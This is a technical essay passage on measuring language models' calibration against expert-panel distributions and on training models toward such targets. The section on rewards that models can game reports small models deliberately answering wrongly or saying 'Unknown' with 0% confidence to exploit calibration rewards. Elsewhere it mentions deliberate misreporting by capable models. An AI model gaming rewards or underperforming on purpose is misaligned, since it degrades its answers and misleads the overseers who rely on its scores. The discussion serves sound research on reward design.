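A panel of language models isn't good enough to be the only standard on a contested question. A model tested against the panel could pass because it shares the panel's errors, especially if it belongs to the same family as the panellists. Training a model to match the panel is riskier still. It would build those errors into the model, and because model panels tend to produce narrow ranges, it would also make the model overconfident.

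## Measuring a model against the target

Once a developer has a target, a tester needs a distribution from the model to compare with it. A language model can express uncertainty in several ways, and these often give different results. The tester also has to choose a measure of distance and decide what distance is too small to matter.

### Ways to get a distribution from a model

The simplest method is to give the model the experts' question in the experts' format and ask for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles or a single probability. The tester can compare the model's answer directly with the experts' answers, and it is also what a user would see. But the stated number is generated text too, and it may have little to do with what drives the model's other answers.

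Testers can also ask the same question many times and see how the answers vary. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, group answers that mean the same thing and take the largest group's share as a measure of confidence. If seven of ten answers say that the ice sheets will add more than half a metre to sea level, the confidence is 70%. This method can badly overstate confidence on a contested question. A model that puts the chance at 60% and always names the likelier outcome will give the same answer all ten times, so its measured confidence will be 100%. It is safer to sample the model's stated probabilities or quantiles and average those.

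The spread of answers also varies greatly between models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain of its first answer in about 90% of cases, while some other models were completely certain in 20% to 30%.

If the developer gives access to them, a tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a yes-or-no question, the tester divides the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". For a longer answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a question $x$, Yeh and colleagues take the geometric mean:

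$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},x)\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 have a geometric mean of 0.65. This figure mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing, because a model that could write either "half a metre" or "50 centimetres" will split the probability between them.

The last method is to infer the model's belief from its choices. Suppose a sea wall would prevent 100 million in damage if the water rises. If the model recommends building at a cost of 50 million but not at 60 million, it is acting as if the probability of the water rising were between 50% and 60%. This assumes that the model bases its recommendations only on expected cost, which a tester can't check.

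### Stated beliefs and choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to compare a model's statements with its choices without assuming the model's preferences. They described patients to a model and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient has the condition, the choice should add no further information. For example, among patients given a 30% chance, those the model diagnoses with the condition should be no more likely to have it than the rest.

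Researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information missing from its stated probability. The gap was small for the stronger models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama.

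This test requires the true diagnosis, so nobody can run it on questions about the ice sheets in 2100. Yamin and colleagues ran two other checks that don't need an answer. The first is whether a model's choices shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, and one clearly violated it. The second is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives the ice cliffs a 50% chance of collapsing, and gives a half-metre rise a 97% chance if they collapse and 8% if they hold. It should then give the rise a 52.5% chance overall, so an answer of 60% would be inconsistent. In the medical tasks, the models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing every check would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a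 sufficiently capable model.

Other comparisons count against relying on stated confidence alone. *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023) found that agreement among GPT-4's repeated answers to clinical cases separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than its stated confidence did. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) used dice with a known bias and found that a frontier model's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

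For a calibration target, the main measure should still be the model's stated distribution, averaged over several runs, because that is what users read and what the experts were asked to give. The other methods help in deciding how much to trust it.

### Distance from the target

For questions with separate answers, such as yes or no, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence used in the Classical Model, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, where $p_k$ is now the target's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's. If the target is right, the divergence equals how much worse the model's expected logarithmic score is than the target's. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

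Take Experts A and B again, who gave a 23% and a 50% chance that some contribution to sea level would exceed 60 centimetres. With performance weights the target was 23%, and with equal weights it was 36.5%. For a model that says 60%, the divergence from the first target is

$$0.23\ln\frac{0.23}{0.60} + 0.77\ln\frac{0.77}{0.40} = 0.28$$

and from the second it is 0.11. The choice of weights more than doubles the penalty for the same answer. The model is also only 0.02 nats from Expert B, so most of the penalty comes from how little weight B received. A model that said 50% to every question would do better than this one against either target, with 0.15 and 0.04.

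Like the logarithmic score, KL divergence is very sensitive near 0 and 1. A model probability of 1% when the target is 8% gives a divergence of 0.10 nats, almost as much as a probability of 60% when the target is 36.5%. A probability of 0% makes the divergence infinite, so testers should set a minimum probability in advance.

The measure also ignores the order of the answers. If a tester divides sea-level rise into intervals, a model that puts its probability in the interval next to the right one can score as badly as a model that is a metre off. For quantities it is better to compare the cumulative distributions, $F$ for the model and $G$ for the target. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other:

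$$W(F,G) = \int |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx$$

The CRPS, the extension of the Brier score mentioned earlier, normally compares a distribution with the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. No true value is available here, so the tester takes the expected score under the target and subtracts the score the target itself would expect. What remains is

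$$\int \left(F(x)-G(x)\right)^2 dx$$

This is the algebra that showed that the Brier score is proper, applied at every threshold. Squaring gives a few large gaps more weight than many small ones.

Suppose the model gave quantiles of 25, 70 and 85 centimetres, which imply the same 60% chance of exceeding 60. With flat densities between the quantiles and the same outer limits as before, 3 and 87 centimetres, the results are:

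| Measure | From the performance-weighted target | From the equal-weighted target |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, chance of more than 60 cm | 0.28 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Wasserstein distance | 23 cm | 12.5 cm |
| Excess CRPS | 7.8 cm | 2.8 cm |

The weights matter a lot whichever measure the tester picks. The last two measures depend on the units, so the tester should divide each by the width of the target's 90% range before averaging over different quantities.

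### The finest difference worth scoring

A second panel of equally good experts would have given a different target. In the malware study, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If sea-level panels differed as much, a second panel might have given 53.1% instead of the equally weighted target of 36.5%. The model that gave 60% would then be 0.01 nats from the target instead of 0.11. A distance smaller than the gap between panels is therefore no evidence that a model is wrong, because other experts would be just as far away.

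Rankings can change with the panel for the same reason. If one model gives 40% and another gives 50%, the first model scores better against the first panel but worse against the second. Averaging over many questions mostly cancels out random differences between the panels, but it doesn't remove the difference if one panel is generally more pessimistic. The best remedy is to have two panels answer some of the same questions and to report the distance between their answers alongside the model's score. Comparing random halves of one panel is cheaper, but it misses any bias from who organized the panel and whom they invited.

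### Whether confidence falls where experts disagree

A tester without a full target can still ask whether a model is less confident on the questions that divide experts. If $c_j$ is the model's confidence on question $j$ and $d_j$ is the standard deviation of the experts' answers, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(c,d)}{\sigma_c\,\sigma_d}$$

It should be negative. Some testers report the slope of $c$ on $d$ instead, which shows how far confidence falls.

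Models usually pass the weak version of this test. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when three human annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three differed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models also disagree with one another more about texts that people disagree about.

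Models often lower their confidence only slightly when experts disagree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared models' confidence on scoring decisions where human raters were unanimous with decisions where they split. Claude Haiku's average fell from 91% to 83%, but Gemini Lite's fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Both drops were statistically significant, though a user would hardly notice the second. A model's answers can also vary about as much overall as the experts' do, but on different items, as a DeepSeek model's did in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026).

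Even a strong correlation between expert disagreement and a model's uncertainty would not be enough for a calibration target. If ten experts all say 50%, they don't disagree at all, but a model that matched them would be as uncertain as possible.

### Fifteen models and the economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. It uses a standing panel of leading academic economists in the United States and Europe, run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. The panelists vote on propositions about economic policy and state their confidence from 1 to 10. The data cover 45,983 responses from 179 experts to 885 propositions between 2011 and January 2026. Gürdal and Torul put the same propositions to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. One prompt told each model to answer as an expert economist, choose one of five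 options, give brief reasons and state its confidence.

| Answer | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | not offered |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 5.78 | 7.47 |

The models almost never chose "Strongly Agree", yet they reported more confidence than the economists. When Gürdal and Torul compared the models' written reasons with model-written examples for each answer, 22% of the weight fell on "Strongly Agree". For 12 of the 15 models, stated confidence had no significant relation to how mixed the reasons were. A tester could have judged the same models cautious from the chosen options alone or bold from the stated confidence alone.

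Models chose the experts' most common answer 45% to 65% of the time, and did worse where the experts disagreed. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the experts' votes on the five-point scale, the models' average error was about 0.43 points higher. Models also did worse on recent propositions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul allowed for expert disagreement and uncertainty.

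Part of a model's larger error on contested propositions comes from measuring it against the most common answer. If 40% of economists agree with a proposition and 35% disagree, a model that disagrees is scored as two points away from the most common answer, even though it gives the same answer as 35% of economists. An individual economist would also match the most common answer less often on such a proposition than on one with broad agreement.

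The confidence results don't have that problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence by 2.5 points out of 10 for each one-point rise in the experts' standard deviation, while Grok 4.1 lowered its by only 0.7. Grok 4.1 had an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10 and chose "Uncertain" less than 1% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for Claude.

Gürdal and Torul also report that 13 of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error than the economists. This doesn't mean that the models are better at estimating their own limits. Accuracy here means agreeing with the most common vote, and the most confident economists tend to hold minority views, which count as wrong. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy gives nearly the opposite ranking, at 5.4 points for the economists and more for 14 of the 15 models.

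The study has other limits. By a keyword count, 134 of the propositions are about what should be done, and every model matched the experts less often on those. Gürdal and Torul used only one prompt and left optional reasoning modes off, and all five companies have since released newer models. The votes also record opinions without calibration questions or discussion, so they can be used to compare models with a profession but not as a calibration target.

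### Tests in medicine and climate science

Every two years, breast cancer specialists at the St. Gallen conference vote on treatments for which the evidence is ambiguous. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) put 81 of the 2025 conference's questions to four models. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question, and the vote shares were still unpublished, so the models couldn't look them up.

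The models chose the experts' most common answer 54% to 64% of the time. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured consensus in a way that allows for the number of options $k$:

$$\text{consensus strength} = 100 \times \frac{P_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the share of experts choosing the most common answer. Each 20-point rise roughly doubled the odds that a model would agree with the panel. They also compared the results with guessing. On questions with two options, the models agreed with the panel 65% of the time, which was not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. On questions with five or more they agreed only 43% of the time, but chance would give 19%.

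The study's most useful step was to examine the disagreements. On 40 questions, no more than two of the four models matched the panel. An oncologist on the team read the models' reasons and found missing evidence or poor reasoning in 18 cases, a defensible alternative in 14, and an option that fit the evidence but that the panel had underrated in eight. Automatically counting every departure from the panel as an error would therefore have been wrong in 22 of the 40 cases. However, the oncologist knew how the panel had voted, and another might have sorted the cases differently.

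In climate science, the main test still uses the IPCC confidence labels. Lacombe and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason made it more overconfident on this test, so testers should report the reasoning setting. A small text classifier they trained on other IPCC statements got 54% of the labels right, more than any large model without web search, which suggests that a statement's wording partly reveals its label.

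### Counting hedges

A much cruder practice is to count cautious words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) includes an audit of this kind. An AI auditor asks a model about contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, and a program marks each reply that contains no hedging words as unhedged. The audit looks for topics where more than 33% of replies are unhedged, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time. Madras and colleagues used the audit to try out a statistical method, and the model they tested, GPT-4o mini, was already old, but the 67% is still not based on a panel of experts.

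A model passes this audit whether it answers that the ice sheets will "probably" add more than half a metre to sea level or that they "probably" won't, but a plain statement that the chance is 20% could fail. The audit also treats a topic as contested without measuring how much experts disagree about the particular claim.

Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities because different people read the same word differently. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, partly based on a survey of radiologists. They suggest that "maybe" could be a distribution centred on 50%, with 90% of it between about 14% and 86%. Even deciding whether a reply hedges is difficult. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters sorted replies into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement score was only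 0.50 at first, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 1 after they reread the definitions, so the result depends heavily on the coding rules.

Rewarding caution also invites gaming, as medical schools have found. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe exams scored by how well students' judgments match those of an expert panel. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* showed that students could inflate their marks by choosing the neutral answer every time. Including fewer questions where the experts chose the neutral answer would reduce the problem, but might make the exam less representative of real cases.

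### A checklist for testers

- Test the model before anyone publishes the experts' answers. If it can search the web, keep a record of what it reads.
- Use the experts' question and answer format, then repeat the question in several rewordings. Include a reversed version, since the chances of "more than 60 centimetres" and "60 centimetres or less" should add up to 100%.
- Ask each version several times in fresh conversations, and report the variation as well as the average.
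- Check the stated probabilities against the model's choices and against its answers to conditional questions.
- Choose the distance measure, the expert weights and any minimum probability before seeing the model's answers. Report the result under at least one other set of weights.
- Give the distance between two human panels, or between halves of one panel, next to the model's distance.
- Include a dummy model that always says 50%, or always gives a very wide range. If it does well, the questions can't distinguish good judgment from hedging.
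- Score factual questions separately from those that involve values.
- Mix in resolved questions from the same field, so that the model also faces a test against the truth.
- Have specialists review large departures from the target without knowing which answer came from the model and which from the panel.
- Record the model's version, the date, the prompt and the reasoning setting.

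## Training a model toward the target

A developer whose model is far from the target can try to train it closer, either directly or indirectly. Direct training uses the experts' distribution as the training label, so the model also learns whatever the panel got wrong. Indirect training teaches the model to state accurate probabilities on resolved questions, in the hope that it will do the same on contested ones. Nobody has tested whether this accuracy carries over to questions like how the ice sheets will change by 2100.

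### The experts' distribution as a label

An ordinary training label is a single answer, such as "yes". A soft label is a distribution over the answers, such as 36.5% "yes" and 63.5% "no". Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy between the target $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The term $H(p)$ is the target's entropy, which measures how spread out the target is and doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the target. For a target of 36.5%, the loss is 0.66 if the model also gives 36.5% and 0.77 if it gives 60%.

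The developer doesn't have to pool the experts first. Suppose each training example uses one expert's distribution as its label, and expert $i$ comes up with probability $w_i$. The average loss is

$$\sum_i w_i H(p_i,q) = -\sum_k \Big(\sum_i w_i p_{ik}\Big)\ln q_k = H\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i,\; q\Big)$$

which is the cross-entropy from the linear pool. If Experts A and B, who said 23% and 50%, come up equally often, the model learns 36.5%. If A comes up three times as often as B, it learns about 30%. A developer who puts a panel's answers into the training data without thinking about weights has still set them, because an expert whose answers appear twice counts double.

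In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), training on single outcomes drawn from a distribution took roughly ten times as many updates as training on the distribution itself. The distribution a model learns depends on the direction of the divergence. Minimizing the average of $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$ instead would teach the model the geometric pool.

Users of a language model read the number it writes, which complicates training. Suppose six glaciologists say 95% and four say 10%, and the developer trains the model to write out one randomly drawn answer. The model learns to write "95%" six times in ten and "10%" four times in ten, and may never write the average, "61%". The developer can fix this by rewarding a small squared gap between the model's number and the drawn expert's number, because the average then gets the best expected reward. With randomly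 drawn 95% quantiles, however, the same reward leads to quantile averaging, which gives ranges that are too narrow when experts disagree. For quantities, the developer should therefore build the linear pool first and read the quantiles off it.

### Soft labels from annotators

Most of the evidence for soft labels comes from data in which many people label the same text or image. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026), first posted in November 2025, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues argue that where annotators genuinely disagree, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth" and that reducing it to a majority vote throws information away. They trained small classifiers on three datasets, once with majority labels and once with soft labels, and measured the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution:

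| Task | Labels per item | Majority labels | Soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| How polite a text is | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| What an ambiguous photograph shows | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

The average reduction across the three tasks is 20%. The abstract gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for photographs alone. Soft labels didn't reduce accuracy, and on the sentence task they raised it from 51.8% to 55.3%. The correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and the annotators' rose by 61% on average, although on the sentence task it reached only 0.28, up from 0.13.

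Soft labels could also come from a model, which would be much cheaper. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this on two sets of digit images, one handwritten and one made by blending two digits. The blended images came with labels generated by a model. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, with about six people per image. The human majority disagreed with the model's label on about a third of the blended images. These are the results for the most capable of three small networks, on blended images that divided the annotators:

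| Labels used in training | Correct by the model's labels | Correct by the human majority | KL divergence from human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels | 88% | 56% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 57% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 59% | 65% | 0.48 |

The network trained on the model's labels scores very well against labels from the model but worse against labels from people, a small example of the circularity problem with model panels. Pavlovic and colleagues also separated two benefits that earlier work had combined. Half of the 8.8-point gain in accuracy, measured against human labels, came from correcting the majority answer, and half came from the soft labels themselves. But they used only digits, small networks and one method of generating labels, and they warn against extending the results to language or medicine.

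Neither study shows that a panel's distribution is the ground truth about the ice sheets. Politeness depends largely on how people react, so the distribution of their reactions may be all there is to learn, and 100 annotators will estimate it better than ten. But sea level will rise by one particular amount. Asking 100 glaciologists instead of ten would better estimate opinion in the field, but it wouldn't remove an error they share.

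Someone may handwrite a 7 that most people read as a 1. A network trained on soft labels from those readers will predict well how people read the digit, but it will be bad at predicting which digit the writer meant. Answering a contested question is like working out what the writer meant when nobody can ask the writer. Soft-label training is mathematically guaranteed to move a model toward the panel's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

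### Calibration from questions with answers

The indirect route usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding only correct answers encourages confident guessing. Damani and colleagues developed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

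$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The model does best by stating $q = p$, and its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This expected reward rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the separate reward for correctness, the model could get a higher expected reward by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would have an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get 0.

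Damani and colleagues chose the squared penalty over the logarithmic score because the squared penalty can never exceed 1. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer at 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher. A larger bonus for correctness would shrink the range of probabilities where this happens but never eliminate it.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and trained another copy on mathematics. The table gives expected calibration error on the training subject and on other datasets:

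| Training | Accuracy on the training subject | Error on the training subject | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Facts: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Facts: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on other datasets worse than it was before training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR's calibration error on those datasets is still large.

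### Rewards that models can game

The size of the penalty matters as well as its limit. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the squared penalty is doubled, a deliberate error earns a model more reward than its best answer whenever that answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. A small model trained this way learned to exploit the reward selectively. Compared with a model rewarded only for correctness, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

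A model can game the reward this way only if it chooses the claim whose probability it states. A panel question such as "How likely is a rise of more than half a metre?" fixes the claim in advance, so the model can't pick a wrong answer on purpose. But in longer replies, a model might still learn to make only claims that are easy to rate.

The training algorithm can make a model's forecasts worse even when the reward is sound. A common method called GRPO generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and often divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the answers all state probabilities near 80% for an event whose true probability is 70%. Under the Brier score, training should raise the model's probability slightly when the event happens and lower it much more when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation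 makes the two changes about equal in size. Since the event happens 70% of the time, the model drifts toward 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses this distortion for questions with several outcomes and finds that it makes forecasts worse while barely changing accuracy, so developers should leave out the division.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately because changes that improve accuracy can make calibration worse.

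Contested questions often have several plausible answers, and some newer training takes this into account. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a model for listing $K$ different answers with a confidence for each:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be correct, this calibration term cut the error for whole lists of three diagnoses from 0.13 to 0.02. It worked badly on hard factual questions with one correct answer. The model's three answers included the correct one only 27% of the time, but its confidences tended to add up to 100%. This is harmless if the answers cover every possibility, as intervals of sea-level rise do. Otherwise, the prompt should include "something else" as an answer.

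### How far the skill carries over

Gains from calibration training carry over to new subjects unevenly. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a version of the Brier score and tested them on four unfamiliar datasets. A Llama model's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.19 to 0.04, but a Qwen model's error on school mathematics stayed at 0.13.

A model that is well calibrated on the subject it was trained on may still be poorly calibrated on others. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on mathematics and compared its stated confidence with the predictions of a separate network that estimated whether the answer would be correct. On hard mathematics, the separate network had the lower error, 0.06 against 0.18. On obscure factual questions, its error was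 0.67, while the error of stated confidence was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable skill independent of knowledge. The model did improve, but it answered only 6% of the factual questions correctly and still overstated its chances by about 46 points.

Forecasting questions are closer to contested ones, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that training on resolved outcomes improved Brier scores and calibration on 293 independently written questions from Metaculus. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a model search the web during training and rewarded it for better Brier scores on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Calibration error on new questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

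Training improved the model's calibration but did not make it a good forecaster. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than those of four much larger models, but all five did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The market price scored 0.189. On the 104 questions that the market had priced between 30% and 70%, the trained model's lead over the other models grew, but its score of 0.274 was still worse than the market's 0.232.

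These questions resolved within 90 days of the forecast. Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that resolved questions may already be in a model's training data, so a fair test needs questions that were still open during training. No study cited here tests whether calibration learned on questions that resolve within weeks holds for questions that take decades to resolve.

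### Noisy outcomes or a biased panel

The main argument for training directly on the target is that single outcomes are poor labels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), a master's-length thesis at Oxford, gives the example of a die. The correct probability of a six is 1/6, but after any one roll, a forecast of 0 or 1, whichever matched the result, would have earned a higher reward. To test the effect, Levy treated the answers to mathematics problems as probabilities and rewarded a small model only on random outcomes drawn from them. In one run, the results were closer to those of a model trained on the probabilities themselves, and in another they were closer to those of a model given no useful reward.

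But noise averages out over many questions, and a panel's bias doesn't. If an event has probability $p$, the average of $n$ outcomes has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. A panel that is wrong by $b$ has a squared error of $b^2$ however often the developer uses it. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

$n$ is 25 for an event with a 20% chance and a panel that is 8 points off. An error of that size is realistic, since the malware panels differed by 16.6 points and at least one of them must have been off by 8.3 or more. So when a question has more than about 25 comparable resolved cases, their outcomes are probably better training labels than the panel's forecast. A developer can find that many cases for elections or annual ice loss, but there are none for the collapse of Antarctica's ice cliffs. The panel's forecast is therefore most useful as a label on questions where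 its bias is hardest to check.

### Failures and how to detect them

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, and a model trained on them may learn to give ranges that are too narrow as well. To check for this, the tester should keep the panel's calibration questions out of training, add other quantities from the field whose true values are now known, and count how many true values fall outside the model's 90% ranges before and after training. If the model's ranges are well calibrated, about ten of 100 independent quantities should fall outside them, and twenty or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

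A model may also memorize the target for each training question and learn nothing more general. Afifi and colleagues saw a related problem when they let models look up the market price. Every model moved close to the price, and none reliably beat it. Withholding the price showed how much the models had depended on it. To test for this with a panel target, the tester can hold out whole fields and also vary the trained questions. In the example with Experts A and B, the equal-weighted chance of more than 60 centimetres is 36.5%, and the same distributions give 9.5% for more than 70. A model that still answers about 36% for 70 centimetres has memorized the target for 60.

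If many targets lie near the middle, training may teach the model to hedge. It would then move closer to the target on contested questions but become less confident on settled ones. The test set should therefore include questions on which specialists are nearly unanimous, and the tester should compare the model's score on resolved questions with that of a dummy model that always outputs 50%. Wu and colleagues met a similar problem when they told a model during training how large the penalty for each mistake would be. It learned to decline too many questions, even when the prompt told it that there was no penalty for mistakes.

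Training a model on questions one at a time doesn't make its answers consistent with each other. Damani and colleagues found that even after RLCR, a model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets. A tester can check consistency by asking about several thresholds, since a rise of more than 80 centimetres can't be more likely than a rise of more than 50 centimetres. The tester can also divide all possible outcomes into separate intervals and check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

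The targets need the same check, because pooling can make them inconsistent. For example, the two experts who considered rapid ice loss in Greenland and in West Antarctica independent had a pooled chance of 50% for each event and 41% for both. The target for West Antarctica given rapid loss in Greenland should therefore be 41/50, or 82%, but pooling the experts' own conditional probabilities would give 50%. The developer should calculate conditional targets from the pooled probabilities for single and joint events.

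A model rewarded for agreeing with experts may learn to follow credentials and ignore arguments. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same calculation many times, attributed at random to a professor of glaciology, a doctoral student or nobody. Credentials are evidence when the model sees only a bare opinion, so some effect is reasonable then, but it should shrink when the model can check the full calculation. The tester should also attribute a calculation with a planted error to the professor and a correct one to the student. If the model then moves toward the professor's answer, training has taught it to defer to credentials.

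### A combined design

Since resolved questions are plentiful and their answers are real, they should probably supply most of the training signal, with the panels kept mainly for testing. This is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it works. With $a$ for known outcomes and $P$ for a panel's pooled probability, the loss would be

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\overline{(q-a)^2}_{\text{resolved}} + \lambda\,\overline{(q-P)^2}_{\text{contested}}$$

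where the bars are averages over questions. Setting $\lambda$ to zero reserves every expert target for evaluation, and this is the safer starting point. A developer who wants the experts to influence training could try a small value such as 0.1.

Forecasting research offers precedents for mixing the two. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training a model only on market predictions makes it hard for the model to surpass the market, and suggests adding a market term to an outcome-based reward. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) blends the outcome of a company takeover with the market's probability. The market's weight starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears resolution. In both cases an outcome eventually corrects the market, but a contested question has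 no such correction, which is a reason to keep $\lambda$ lower.

The developer should put each panel's targets entirely into training or entirely into testing, because questions from one panel share its errors. Of 18 panels covering 300 questions, six might go into training and twelve into testing, with the two groups preferably from different fields. Training on all 18 would leave none for an independent test. The developer should also reduce $\lambda$ if adding the expert targets makes the model worse on resolved questions, although the targets may then have too little weight to help.

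### The missing experiment

No published work seems to have trained a language model on distributions from a structured expert elicitation. Levy comes closest, using the market prices of 512 unresolved Polymarket questions as labels. The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. But the training rewarded closeness to market prices, so this result doesn't show that the smaller model was closer to the truth. Polymarket also differs from a structured elicitation because its traders are self-selected, answer no calibration questions and give no reasons.

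A proper comparison would start with one model and train several versions:

1. no further training;
2. resolved questions only;
3. expert distributions only;
4. mostly resolved questions, with expert distributions at a low weight;
5. the same mixture, with the expert distributions shuffled among the questions.

Training on the shuffled version encourages the model to hedge just as much but gives it no information about any particular question. If training on the unshuffled mixture does no better, the model has learned from the experts only to hedge more.

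Researchers would then score every version on disputed questions that resolve within one to three years, using the outcomes rather than the panels' answers. If two versions' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, researchers would need about 440 independent questions, or 26 panels, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the one-year and three-year results would show whether expert labels become more useful as questions take longer to resolve.

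A pilot could begin with Cooke's published data. The 49 studies contain several hundred calibration questions that have both known answers and probability distributions elicited from experts. Researchers could train the model on some of the studies and test it on the rest. Some answers may be in the model's original training data, so researchers would first have to remove any question that the model already answers correctly with a suspiciously narrow range.

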